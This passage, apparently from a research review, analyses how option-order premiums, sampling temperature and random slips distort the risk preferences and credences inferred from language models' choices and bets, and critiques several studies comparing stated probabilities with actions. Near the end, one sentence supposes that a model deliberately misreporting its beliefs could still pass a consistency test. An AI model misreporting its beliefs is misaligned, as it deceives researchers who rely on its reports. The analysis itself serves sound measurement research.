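At a temperature of 1, a lead of 6 means that the model chooses A 99.8% of the time, which matches the answers GPT-4o gave. Yet this model prefers the car to $3,000 by a margin of $1,000, and treating its answers as a 50–50 preference loses that information. The better fit after averaging doesn't distinguish between the two explanations, because averaging cancels a premium whether or not it reflects indifference.

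Token scores would help distinguish a constant premium for A from a habit of answering A when indifferent. The experimenter could raise the amount of money in small steps and, at each step, compute the corrected preference (half the difference between A's score leads over B in the two orders) and the premium (half their sum). If the premium is constant, the corrected preference should rise steadily and cross zero at one amount, while the premium stays the same even at $1,000 and $10,000. If "always A" expresses indifference, the corrected preference should stay near zero wherever the model always answers A, and the premium should disappear once the model has a clear preference.

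An experimenter without access to token scores could test several amounts of money. If GPT-4o always answered A at both $2,500 and $3,500 but reliably chose $3,500 over $2,500, the car couldn't be worth exactly as much as both amounts. The answers would then show a range of amounts in which an option's position outweighs the difference in value.

Buchanan and Foster's results are evidence against the constant premium. Six of the seven open-weight models had a larger premium on identical portfolios than on ordinary menus, and Qwen 3 (14B)'s was more than five times as large. This suggests that models treat exact ties differently. The results are weaker evidence about near ties, such as $3,000 and a car, because a model can recognise two identical descriptions without weighing them. The premium may grow as the options become closer in value.

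### Corrections and where they fail

#### Random order and averaging

The simplest correction is to put the options in random order each time. The gamble then comes first about half the time, so the premium no longer favours it on average, but the premium still affects every choice. At a low temperature, position can decide the answer, so random order turns a systematic bias into what looks like choice noise. Ge and colleagues fitted their models' choices with a formula that has no term for order. If a model's choices switch with the order, the formula can fit them only by treating the model as less decisive. This may partly explain why conversational models came out far less decisive than reasoning models.

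Presenting each menu in both orders and averaging the two choice frequencies gives the same result on average as randomizing the order, with less chance variation. In the logit model with a constant position premium, the averaged frequency is exactly 50% at the true point of indifference, because the excess in one order equals the shortfall in the other. However, the averaged choice curve is flatter around that point. In the risk-neutral model with κ = 0.1 and a temperature of 1, a 50% chance of $100 would be chosen over a sure $40 73% of the time without position bias. With a premium of a = 1, it is chosen 88% of the time in one order and 50% in the other, which average to 69%. Converting this average back into log odds gives 0.80 instead of 1.

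Lower temperatures make the flattening worse. At a temperature of 0.25, the average is 75%, whereas a model without the premium would choose the gamble 98% of the time. At a temperature of zero, the average is exactly 50% for every sure amount between $40 and $60, so the choices don't show where in that range the indifference point is.

Averaging the two orders can bias the estimate when the range runs into the end of a price list. Suppose the same model, at a temperature of zero, chooses between a 5% chance of $100 and each of 20 sure amounts from $2.50 to $97.50. It takes the gamble three times when the gamble comes first, which implies a value of $15, and never when the gamble comes second. The average count gives a certainty equivalent of $7.50, so a risk-neutral model looks slightly risk seeking, with an r of about 1.16.

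#### Halving the difference of log odds

Buchanan and Foster's correction for open-weight models avoids the flattening by averaging the scores before they become probabilities. The correction takes half the difference between A's lead in the original menu and A's lead in the mirrored one. This cancels the premium, whatever its size, and leaves only the utility difference. The premium may vary from menu to menu, as long as it is the same in both versions of each menu.

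Recovering the utility lead by swapping the options requires token scores or very many answers. Suppose the premium for A is 7.7 and the utility lead is 1.4. A then leads B by 9.1 in one order and 6.3 in the other, and half the difference gives the utility lead of 1.4. But at a temperature of 1, the model would choose B only about once in 9,000 answers in the first order and once in 540 in the second. With twenty answers in each order, all of them would almost certainly be A, and the log odds estimated from them would be infinite in both orders.

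Raising the temperature can help here. At a temperature of 2, the same model would choose B about 1% and 4% of the time, a difference detectable with a few thousand answers, and multiplying the log odds by 2 restores the original scale. Yin and colleagues also propose using temperature to recover preferences that order effects distort. A higher temperature does not remove the bias by itself, because it shrinks the premium and the utility difference by the same factor. *BiasBusters* (2025), a study of how models choose between equivalent software tools, found that higher temperatures softened the extreme preferences but left the overall pattern similar.

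For the closed models, the constant in Buchanan and Foster's fitted curve accounts for a premium that is the same on every menu, but not for one that changes sign between menus, as Qwen 3 (8B)'s did.

#### Estimating a prior for the labels

Presenting every menu in both orders doubles the computation, and the number of possible orders grows quickly with more options. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* proposes PriDe, a method that estimates the model's prior preference for each label and separates it from the model's answers. It works without correct answers and adds very little computation. With two options, the equivalent is to measure A's premium on a few menus and subtract it from A's lead on the others.

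This works only if the premium carries over from one set of menus to another. For Qwen 3 (14B), the premium is about 7.7 on identical portfolios but averages only 1.4 on ordinary menus. Subtracting 7.7 from every lead would create a bias against the first place worth about 10 points of return. For Qwen 3 (8B), the premium is 0.30 on the selected menus but negative on the random ones, so subtracting 0.30 would increase the bias on the random menus.

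#### Training the bias away

When Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 (8B) to be almost risk neutral, their first version chose the first of two identical portfolios 57% of the time. They then added penalties for unequal scores on identical portfolios and for score gaps that did not reverse when the options were swapped. The share fell to 49.9%, and the index for identical options rose from 0.61 to 0.99. This training is useful for deploying the model, but not for studying what the original model preferred, because it replaces those preferences.

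#### When the premium depends on the option

All these corrections assume that being listed first adds as much to the gamble's score as to the sure amount's. Suppose it adds 1.5 score units to the gamble but only 0.5 to the sure amount, perhaps because a large prize attracts more attention at the start of a menu. Averaging the log odds of the two orders then leaves half the difference, 0.5, in the gamble's favour. With κ = 0.1, a 50% chance of $100 seems to be worth $55 to a risk-neutral model, and r comes out at about 1.16. The two orders give only two log odds per menu, too few to determine a utility difference and two premiums. Identical options help only if the premium is the same for two copies of the gamble as for the gamble next to a sure amount, and Buchanan and Foster's results make that doubtful.

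Reordering the options does not remove a bias caused by their content. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* found that models could often pick the right answer to a legal question from the options alone, and changing the order of the options did not prevent this. In a gamble experiment, a word such as "guaranteed" might similarly bias choices whether the sure amount comes first or second, and only changing the wording would reveal it.

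Removing the skew also doesn't make the remaining choices right. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) points out that a model can give the same wrong answer in every order. A model that misreads a 5% chance as 50% will take the long shot over the sure $10 whichever comes first, so it will still look strongly risk seeking after a perfect correction for position.

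## Betting experiments: how noise and order distort inferred credence

A position premium changes the dollar value of a bet as much as it changes the value of a gamble, but an experimenter who studies bets reads those dollars as a probability. Suppose a risk-neutral model gives a proposition a credence of 5%, and a bet pays $100 if the proposition is true. The scale κ is 0.1 score units per dollar, and the first place on the menu has a premium of 1 score unit. The bet is worth $5 to the model. Against a sure amount of x dollars, the bet's lead in token score is

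0.1 × (5 − x) + 1 when the bet comes first

0.1 × (5 − x) − 1 when the bet comes second

With the bet first, the model is indifferent at $15, so the experimenter infers a credence of 15%, three times its true credence. With the bet second, it would be indifferent at −$5, so it is more likely to refuse the bet than take it at every positive price. Even if the alternative were worth nothing, it would take the bet only 38% of the time at a temperature of 1. An experimenter who always listed the bet second would conclude that the model considers the proposition impossible.

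The general rule is

implied credence = q ± a/(κ × prize)

with a plus sign when the bet comes first. The temperature drops out, as it did for gambles. The error is the same for every credence, so it does the most damage to small ones. A credence of 50% comes out as 60% or 40%, which is wrong but still recognisable.

A larger prize makes the error smaller, as long as κ stays at 0.1:

| Prize | Implied credence, bet first | Implied credence, bet second |
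|---|---|---|
| $10 | 100% (takes the bet over any sure amount up to $10) | 0% (refuses at every price) |
| $100 | 15% | 0% (refuses at every price) |
| $1,000 | 6% | 4% |
| $10,000 | 5.1% | 4.9% |

If κ falls in proportion to the prize, as it would under contextual utility, κ × prize stays at 10 and the error stays at ten percentage points whatever the prize. Buchanan and Foster found that κ was higher on menus with smaller differences, which is a reason to doubt that κ is constant. An experimenter can check by running the bet in both orders at two prizes, one ten times the other. If κ is constant, the gap between the credences implied by the two orders should be a tenth as large at the larger prize.

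### Two bets with the same prize

If a stated chance p of $100 replaces the sure amount, both options offer the same prize, and the inferred credence no longer depends on the model's utility for money. The bet's lead is then κ · u($100) · (q − p), plus or minus the premium. Without a premium, the model would be indifferent at p = q.

The premium still moves that point, producing the same errors as before. In the example, κ · u($100) is 10 score units, so the model is indifferent at a stated chance of 15% when the bet comes first. When the bet comes second, the chance would have to fall to −5% for the model to be indifferent.

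Removing the error from utility can make the estimate worse. Suppose the model's true credence is 5% and its utility is the square root of money, again with 10 score units between $100 and nothing. If the bet comes first and the alternative is a sure amount, the model is indifferent at $2.25, and an experimenter who assumes risk neutrality infers a credence of 2.25%. The curved utility pulls the estimate down and the premium for coming first pushes it up, so the two errors partly cancel. The same-prize design removes only the error from utility and gives 15%, which is further from 5%.

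Averaging the credences implied by the two orders gives exactly 5%, but only if the experimenter can estimate an indifference point below zero, which token scores or a fitted choice curve allow. Counting choices on a price list that stops near zero overstates the credence, just as it overstated the value of the long-shot gamble.

### Trembles make a confident model look unsure

When credence is inferred by counting accepted bets, trembles pull the estimate towards the middle of the price list, as they do with gambles. With ω at 0.2 and the earlier list of 20 sure amounts from $2.50 to $97.50, a credence of 95% in a $100 bet is estimated as 86%. A model whose 95% predictions come true 95% of the time would therefore look underconfident.

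This confident model accepts the bet 17.2 times in 20 on average, and a steady model whose credence really is about 86% accepts it 17 times, so the two cannot be distinguished by the count. They can be distinguished by the individual rows, because the steady model always accepts up to $82.50 and always refuses from $87.50 on, while the confident model accepts about 90% of the time on every row up to $92.50.

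Offering bets on both a proposition and its negation gives a partial check for these distortions, because the two implied credences should add up to 100%. Suppose a risk-neutral model has a credence of 30% in rain. With the premium from the example and each bet always listed first, the implied credences are 40% for rain and 80% for no rain, which add up to 120%. With each bet always listed second, they add up to 80%. Trembles give 34% and 66%, which add up to 100%, so the check detects the premium but not the trembles. Splitting the weather into rain, snow and dry also reveals the trembles, because they move each of the three credences towards 50% and raise the sum to 110%.

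### Bets against a model's stated probability

Five recent studies compare a model's inferred credence with the probability it states when asked, or make a similar comparison. Three of them are not fully independent because they share a co-author, Bryan Wilder of Carnegie Mellon University. A mismatch in any of the five could come from a gap between belief and action, but also from noise in the choice, noise in the stated probability or the order of the options.

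The largest mismatch comes from Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*. They asked seven models about open questions on the forecasting site Metaculus that had opened after the models' training data ended. They measured each model's confidence by asking for a number and by reading the token probabilities of a one-letter answer (T if the event would happen, F if not). They then showed the model the market's probability and told it to bet in line with its beliefs to maximise either expected money or the expected logarithm of money.

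No model chose the side its own confidence favoured in more than 79% of its bets, and the GPT models bet against their own confidence more often than not. With logarithmic utility, most models' bets were further from the best bet for their stated beliefs than a bet of zero would have been. Most models could bet correctly on artificial cases such as a fair coin toss, so poor arithmetic is an unlikely explanation.

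Noise in the bets is also an unlikely explanation. Each model's betting directions under the two utility instructions correlated at about 85–90%. If this means that the bets went the same way on that share of questions, random slips affected only 5–8% of bets, and a model betting on its beliefs would match them 92–95% of the time.

Noise in the measured confidence could matter more. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, repeated requests for the same probability gave answers with a standard deviation of about 0.10. If Pal and colleagues' models were that variable, and a model's belief was 8 percentage points from the market price, its stated probability would fall on the wrong side of the price about 21% of the time. A model that always bet on its true belief would therefore match its stated probability only about 79% of the time.

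Seeing the market price may also change the model's belief. A model that thinks an event is 60% likely and then sees a price of 80% might reasonably revise its belief to 75%. This revision alone never reverses the best bet, because it moves the belief towards the price but not past it. However, it leaves the belief close to the price, where a small error can change which side the model takes.

Random errors of this kind can bring the match down towards 50% but not below it, so the GPT models' result needs a systematic cause. Label bias is one candidate, because the one-letter prompt that Pal and colleagues print always names T first. A bias of 1 score unit towards T would raise a 30% probability of answering T to 54%. The probability of T is also a poor measure of credence, since a decisive model that thinks an event 30% likely should answer F almost every time. But the limit of 79% also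 applies to the stated numbers, so the one-letter answers can't be the whole explanation.

In another experiment, they challenged models' answers and scored each model from −1 to 1 on whether it stood by its confident answers more often than its doubtful ones. The score depended heavily on how they measured confidence. On a set of factual questions, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.64 when they used repeated sampling and −0.89 when they used token probabilities.

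### Contradictions within one answer

Asking for the probability and the action in the same reply avoids some of these problems, because the researcher can compare the action with the belief just stated. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* does this with six small open-weight models from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 families. The researchers wrote 200 cases from 20 domains, such as whether a student will drop out or a machine will fail. They combined each case with five pairs of error costs, which put the break-even credence p* between 9% and 91%, and with eight descriptions of the decision, including an insurance purchase and a bookmaker's bet. With two repetitions, this made 16,000 prompts for each way of asking.

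When the models answered without reasoning, between a quarter and a half of their actions contradicted the probability they gave in the same reply. Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced this to 5–8% in three of the larger models. Fine-tuning with worked calculations reduced it to below 2% in three models on the kinds of decisions they were trained on. Reasoning or training can therefore remove much of the mismatch.

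The researchers dealt with noise in the beliefs explicitly. They compared the probability stated next to the action with the average of five probabilities that the model had given without seeing any payoffs. At their temperature of 0.7, these two numbers differ even if the payoffs have no effect on the belief. The expected difference is

floor = √(2/π) · √(σ_C² + σ_A²/5)

where σ_C is the standard deviation of the probability stated with the action and σ_A that of a single probability stated without payoffs. If both are 0.10, the floor is about 0.087, so an average shift of 9 points could be pure sampling noise. Removing the floor from a measured shift of 0.20 leaves √(0.20² − 0.087²), or 0.18. The shifts that remained for the untrained models answering directly were between 0.16 and 0.24. Sampling noise does not explain these, and seeing the payoffs did change what the models said about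 the probability.

The researchers did not calculate a noise floor for the actions. If a model picks at random with probability ω, these trembles produce a contradiction rate of ω/2, so a rate between a quarter and a half would require random picks in at least half of its answers. Occasional slips on easy cases can't explain such a rate, because the researchers sampled with top-p at 0.95, which discards an action whose probability is below 5% when the other action has the rest. The models must have given the wrong action a substantial chance on many prompts. Comparing the two repetitions of each prompt would show whether the wrong actions were random or stable.

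Option order is a more serious possibility. In all eight descriptions, the answer format lists first the option that pays off if the event happens, as in "BET YES or DECLINE". A model that always chose this option would contradict itself half of the time if its beliefs were spread evenly between 0 and 100%, because the five thresholds average 50%. Random picking would give the same rate, but the position-biased model would make all its mistakes by acting when it should hold. Reversing the two options in the answer format for half of the prompts would settle the question.

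### What an action reveals beyond the stated probability

A researcher who doesn't know a model's utilities cannot tell which action its belief requires. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* therefore tests whether the model's actions contain information about the truth that its stated probability leaves out. The researchers tested GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout on patient descriptions from four medical settings, with 200 cases per setting and five repetitions. In one conversation, the model stated the probability that the patient had a condition. In another, it diagnosed the condition as present or absent, or declined to decide.

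This design tolerates a good deal of noise and bias. The researchers prove that if choices are based on the stated probability, the action gives no further information about the patient, whatever the utilities. This holds for logit choice and other kinds of random error, as long as the error is unrelated to the patient. It also holds for a constant preference for the word "Yes", which acts like a small bonus to the utility of that diagnosis.

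All 16 combinations of model and medical setting failed the test. The table shows the average size of the failure, measured as the percentage by which knowing the action reduced the error in predicting the outcome. It also shows how much the stated probabilities varied between repetitions of the same prompt, and how much they varied when a second prompt announced how the researchers would score the answer.

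| Model | Error reduction from knowing the action | 95% interval | Standard deviation between repetitions | Typical difference between prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | −1.2% to 13.5% | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 1.3% to 8.5% | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | −4.8% to 15.1% | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 6.1% to 24.3% | 0.10 | 0.22 |

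Noise in the stated probability can cause a failure, though, even in a model that acts perfectly on its beliefs. Suppose the model has accurate credences of 40% for half of the patients and 60% for the other half, and diagnoses the condition whenever its credence exceeds 50%. If its stated probabilities scatter around these credences with a standard deviation of 0.10, the model will state 50% for some patients in both groups. Among these patients, 60% of those with a positive diagnosis have the condition, compared with 40% of those with a negative one. The diagnosis adds information only because the stated probability is imprecise. Averaging five statements would reduce the standard deviation to about 0.045.

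This may explain much of the 5–6% gap for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. It explains Llama 4 Scout poorly, because that model varied no more between repetitions than the others but had a gap about three times as large. Llama's stated probabilities also depended heavily on how the researcher asked, moving by 0.22 between the two prompts.

The researchers also tested whether the choices shift consistently towards one diagnosis as the stated probability rises. Nine of the 16 combinations passed a strict version of the test, and another six were consistent with a weaker one. The remaining one, Llama 4 Scout on fever, failed. Passing both tests shows only that some rational chooser with the stated beliefs could have acted as the model did, so a model that deliberately misreported its beliefs could also pass.

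### The case for stated probabilities

Smolin and Wilder give the best evidence that stated probabilities do predict what capable models do. For a yes-or-no decision, they link the belief they infer from a model's answers to its choice by the formula

log odds of acting = α + β · (log odds of the belief)

with separate values of α and β for each of 13 decision prompts. The other three of the 16 prompts ask about the probability, and one of these asks for a number. All answers come from sampling at a temperature of 1.

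For the best models, that single stated number had over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other answers combined. Performance here is the concordance index minus 0.5, the score for random guessing. For example, if the other answers combined give an index of 0.92, the stated number alone gives at least about 0.88. Weaker models' stated probabilities were much less informative.

They also tested for the leftover information found in the medical study. Once they controlled for the inferred belief, the actions of highly capable models had little connection with the truth, and the average relative violation was below 5%. This fits the idea that the earlier failure came partly from relying on one noisy statement. The comparison is not clean, because the inferred belief depends partly on the same actions, which makes the leftover information look smaller.

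However, a prediction can succeed even if the credence is wrong. The concordance index measures whether a model acts more often when its belief is higher, so a model that accepts bets at half the credence it should would score just as well. Smolin and Wilder therefore also calculated the belief at which each model acts half the time, and compared it with the break-even credence that the prompt implied. They described the same decision as a probability threshold, a pair of error costs and a bet, with break-even credences of 5%, 10%, 20% and 33.3%. GPT-5.6 Terra stayed close to the implied values in all three versions. Weaker models often needed a higher belief to accept the bet than to act in the other versions.

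The option to act comes first, labelled A, in all the decision prompts Smolin and Wilder print. Their formula absorbs any premium for the first option into α, so the premium shifts the threshold without making the predictions worse. With a premium of 1 and β = 2, a model that should act at 10% acts at about 6.3%. Weaker models had higher thresholds for bets than for the equivalent decisions, the opposite of what such a premium would produce. Smolin and Wilder mention risk aversion as a possible reason. A bias against the word "bet" or a habit of declining would produce the same pattern.

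A model's belief can also differ between conversations. The researchers had two models reason about a case five times and then asked for a probability five times after each line of reasoning. About half of the variation in the stated probabilities came from differences between the lines of reasoning. A probability from one conversation and a bet from another may therefore disagree because the model reached a different belief in each, and averaging would hide this. When the probability and the decision followed the same reasoning, one usually predicted the other better.

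*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports that models kept answering questions even when the penalties for wrong answers were high and they could avoid them by declining. Their stated confidence was informative, and they would have lost far less by declining whenever it was low. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 9, for example, a model should answer only when it is more than 90% confident. Random error would also lead a model to decline some questions that it should answer, so a steady inclination to answer is hard to attribute to noise. It may instead reflect a preference for answering, which stated probabilities do not measure.

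### Beliefs and utilities that trade off

Smolin and Wilder use stated probabilities as a fixed scale for the beliefs they infer. Helzner's temperature experiment had no stated probabilities. He found that choices made without them determine sensitivity well but don't fully separate beliefs from utilities, because a change in one can offset a change in the other.

Suppose the best prize has a utility of 1, no prize has a utility of 0, and a bet pays half of the best prize if some event happens. A risk-neutral model with a credence of 40% in the event gives the bet an expected utility of 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. A risk-averse model that values half the prize at 0.8 and has a credence of 25% also gives it 0.2. The two models will therefore make identical choices between this bet and any other option of known value. The data can show how sensitive each model is to a gap in expected utility, but not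 whether it is risk-averse or has a low credence in the event.

The sensitivity estimate also depends on assumptions about belief. If every credence moves halfway towards a common value, the differences in expected utility between bets on the same outcomes halve, and doubling the sensitivity restores the original choices. Confident beliefs with noisy choices then can't be distinguished from hesitant beliefs with precise choices, a problem similar to that of trembles on a price list. Helzner's estimates separate the two because his statistical model restricts how beliefs can depend on the descriptions of the options, and because his priors give some values more weight than others.

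Gambles with known chances should break both ties, because the model doesn't have to supply a belief about the chances. But they hardly helped in his simulations, probably because most gambles have a predictable answer. At a sensitivity of 100, close to GPT-4o's on the urns at low temperatures, a model chooses the better option 99% of the time when the gap in expected utility is 0.05, so the researcher learns almost nothing from seeing that choice again. A stated chance is informative when it puts the gamble close to the model's point of indifference. In a betting experiment, this means starting from a rough estimate of the credence, setting the stated chance near it with the same prize on both sides, and presenting the menu in both orders.
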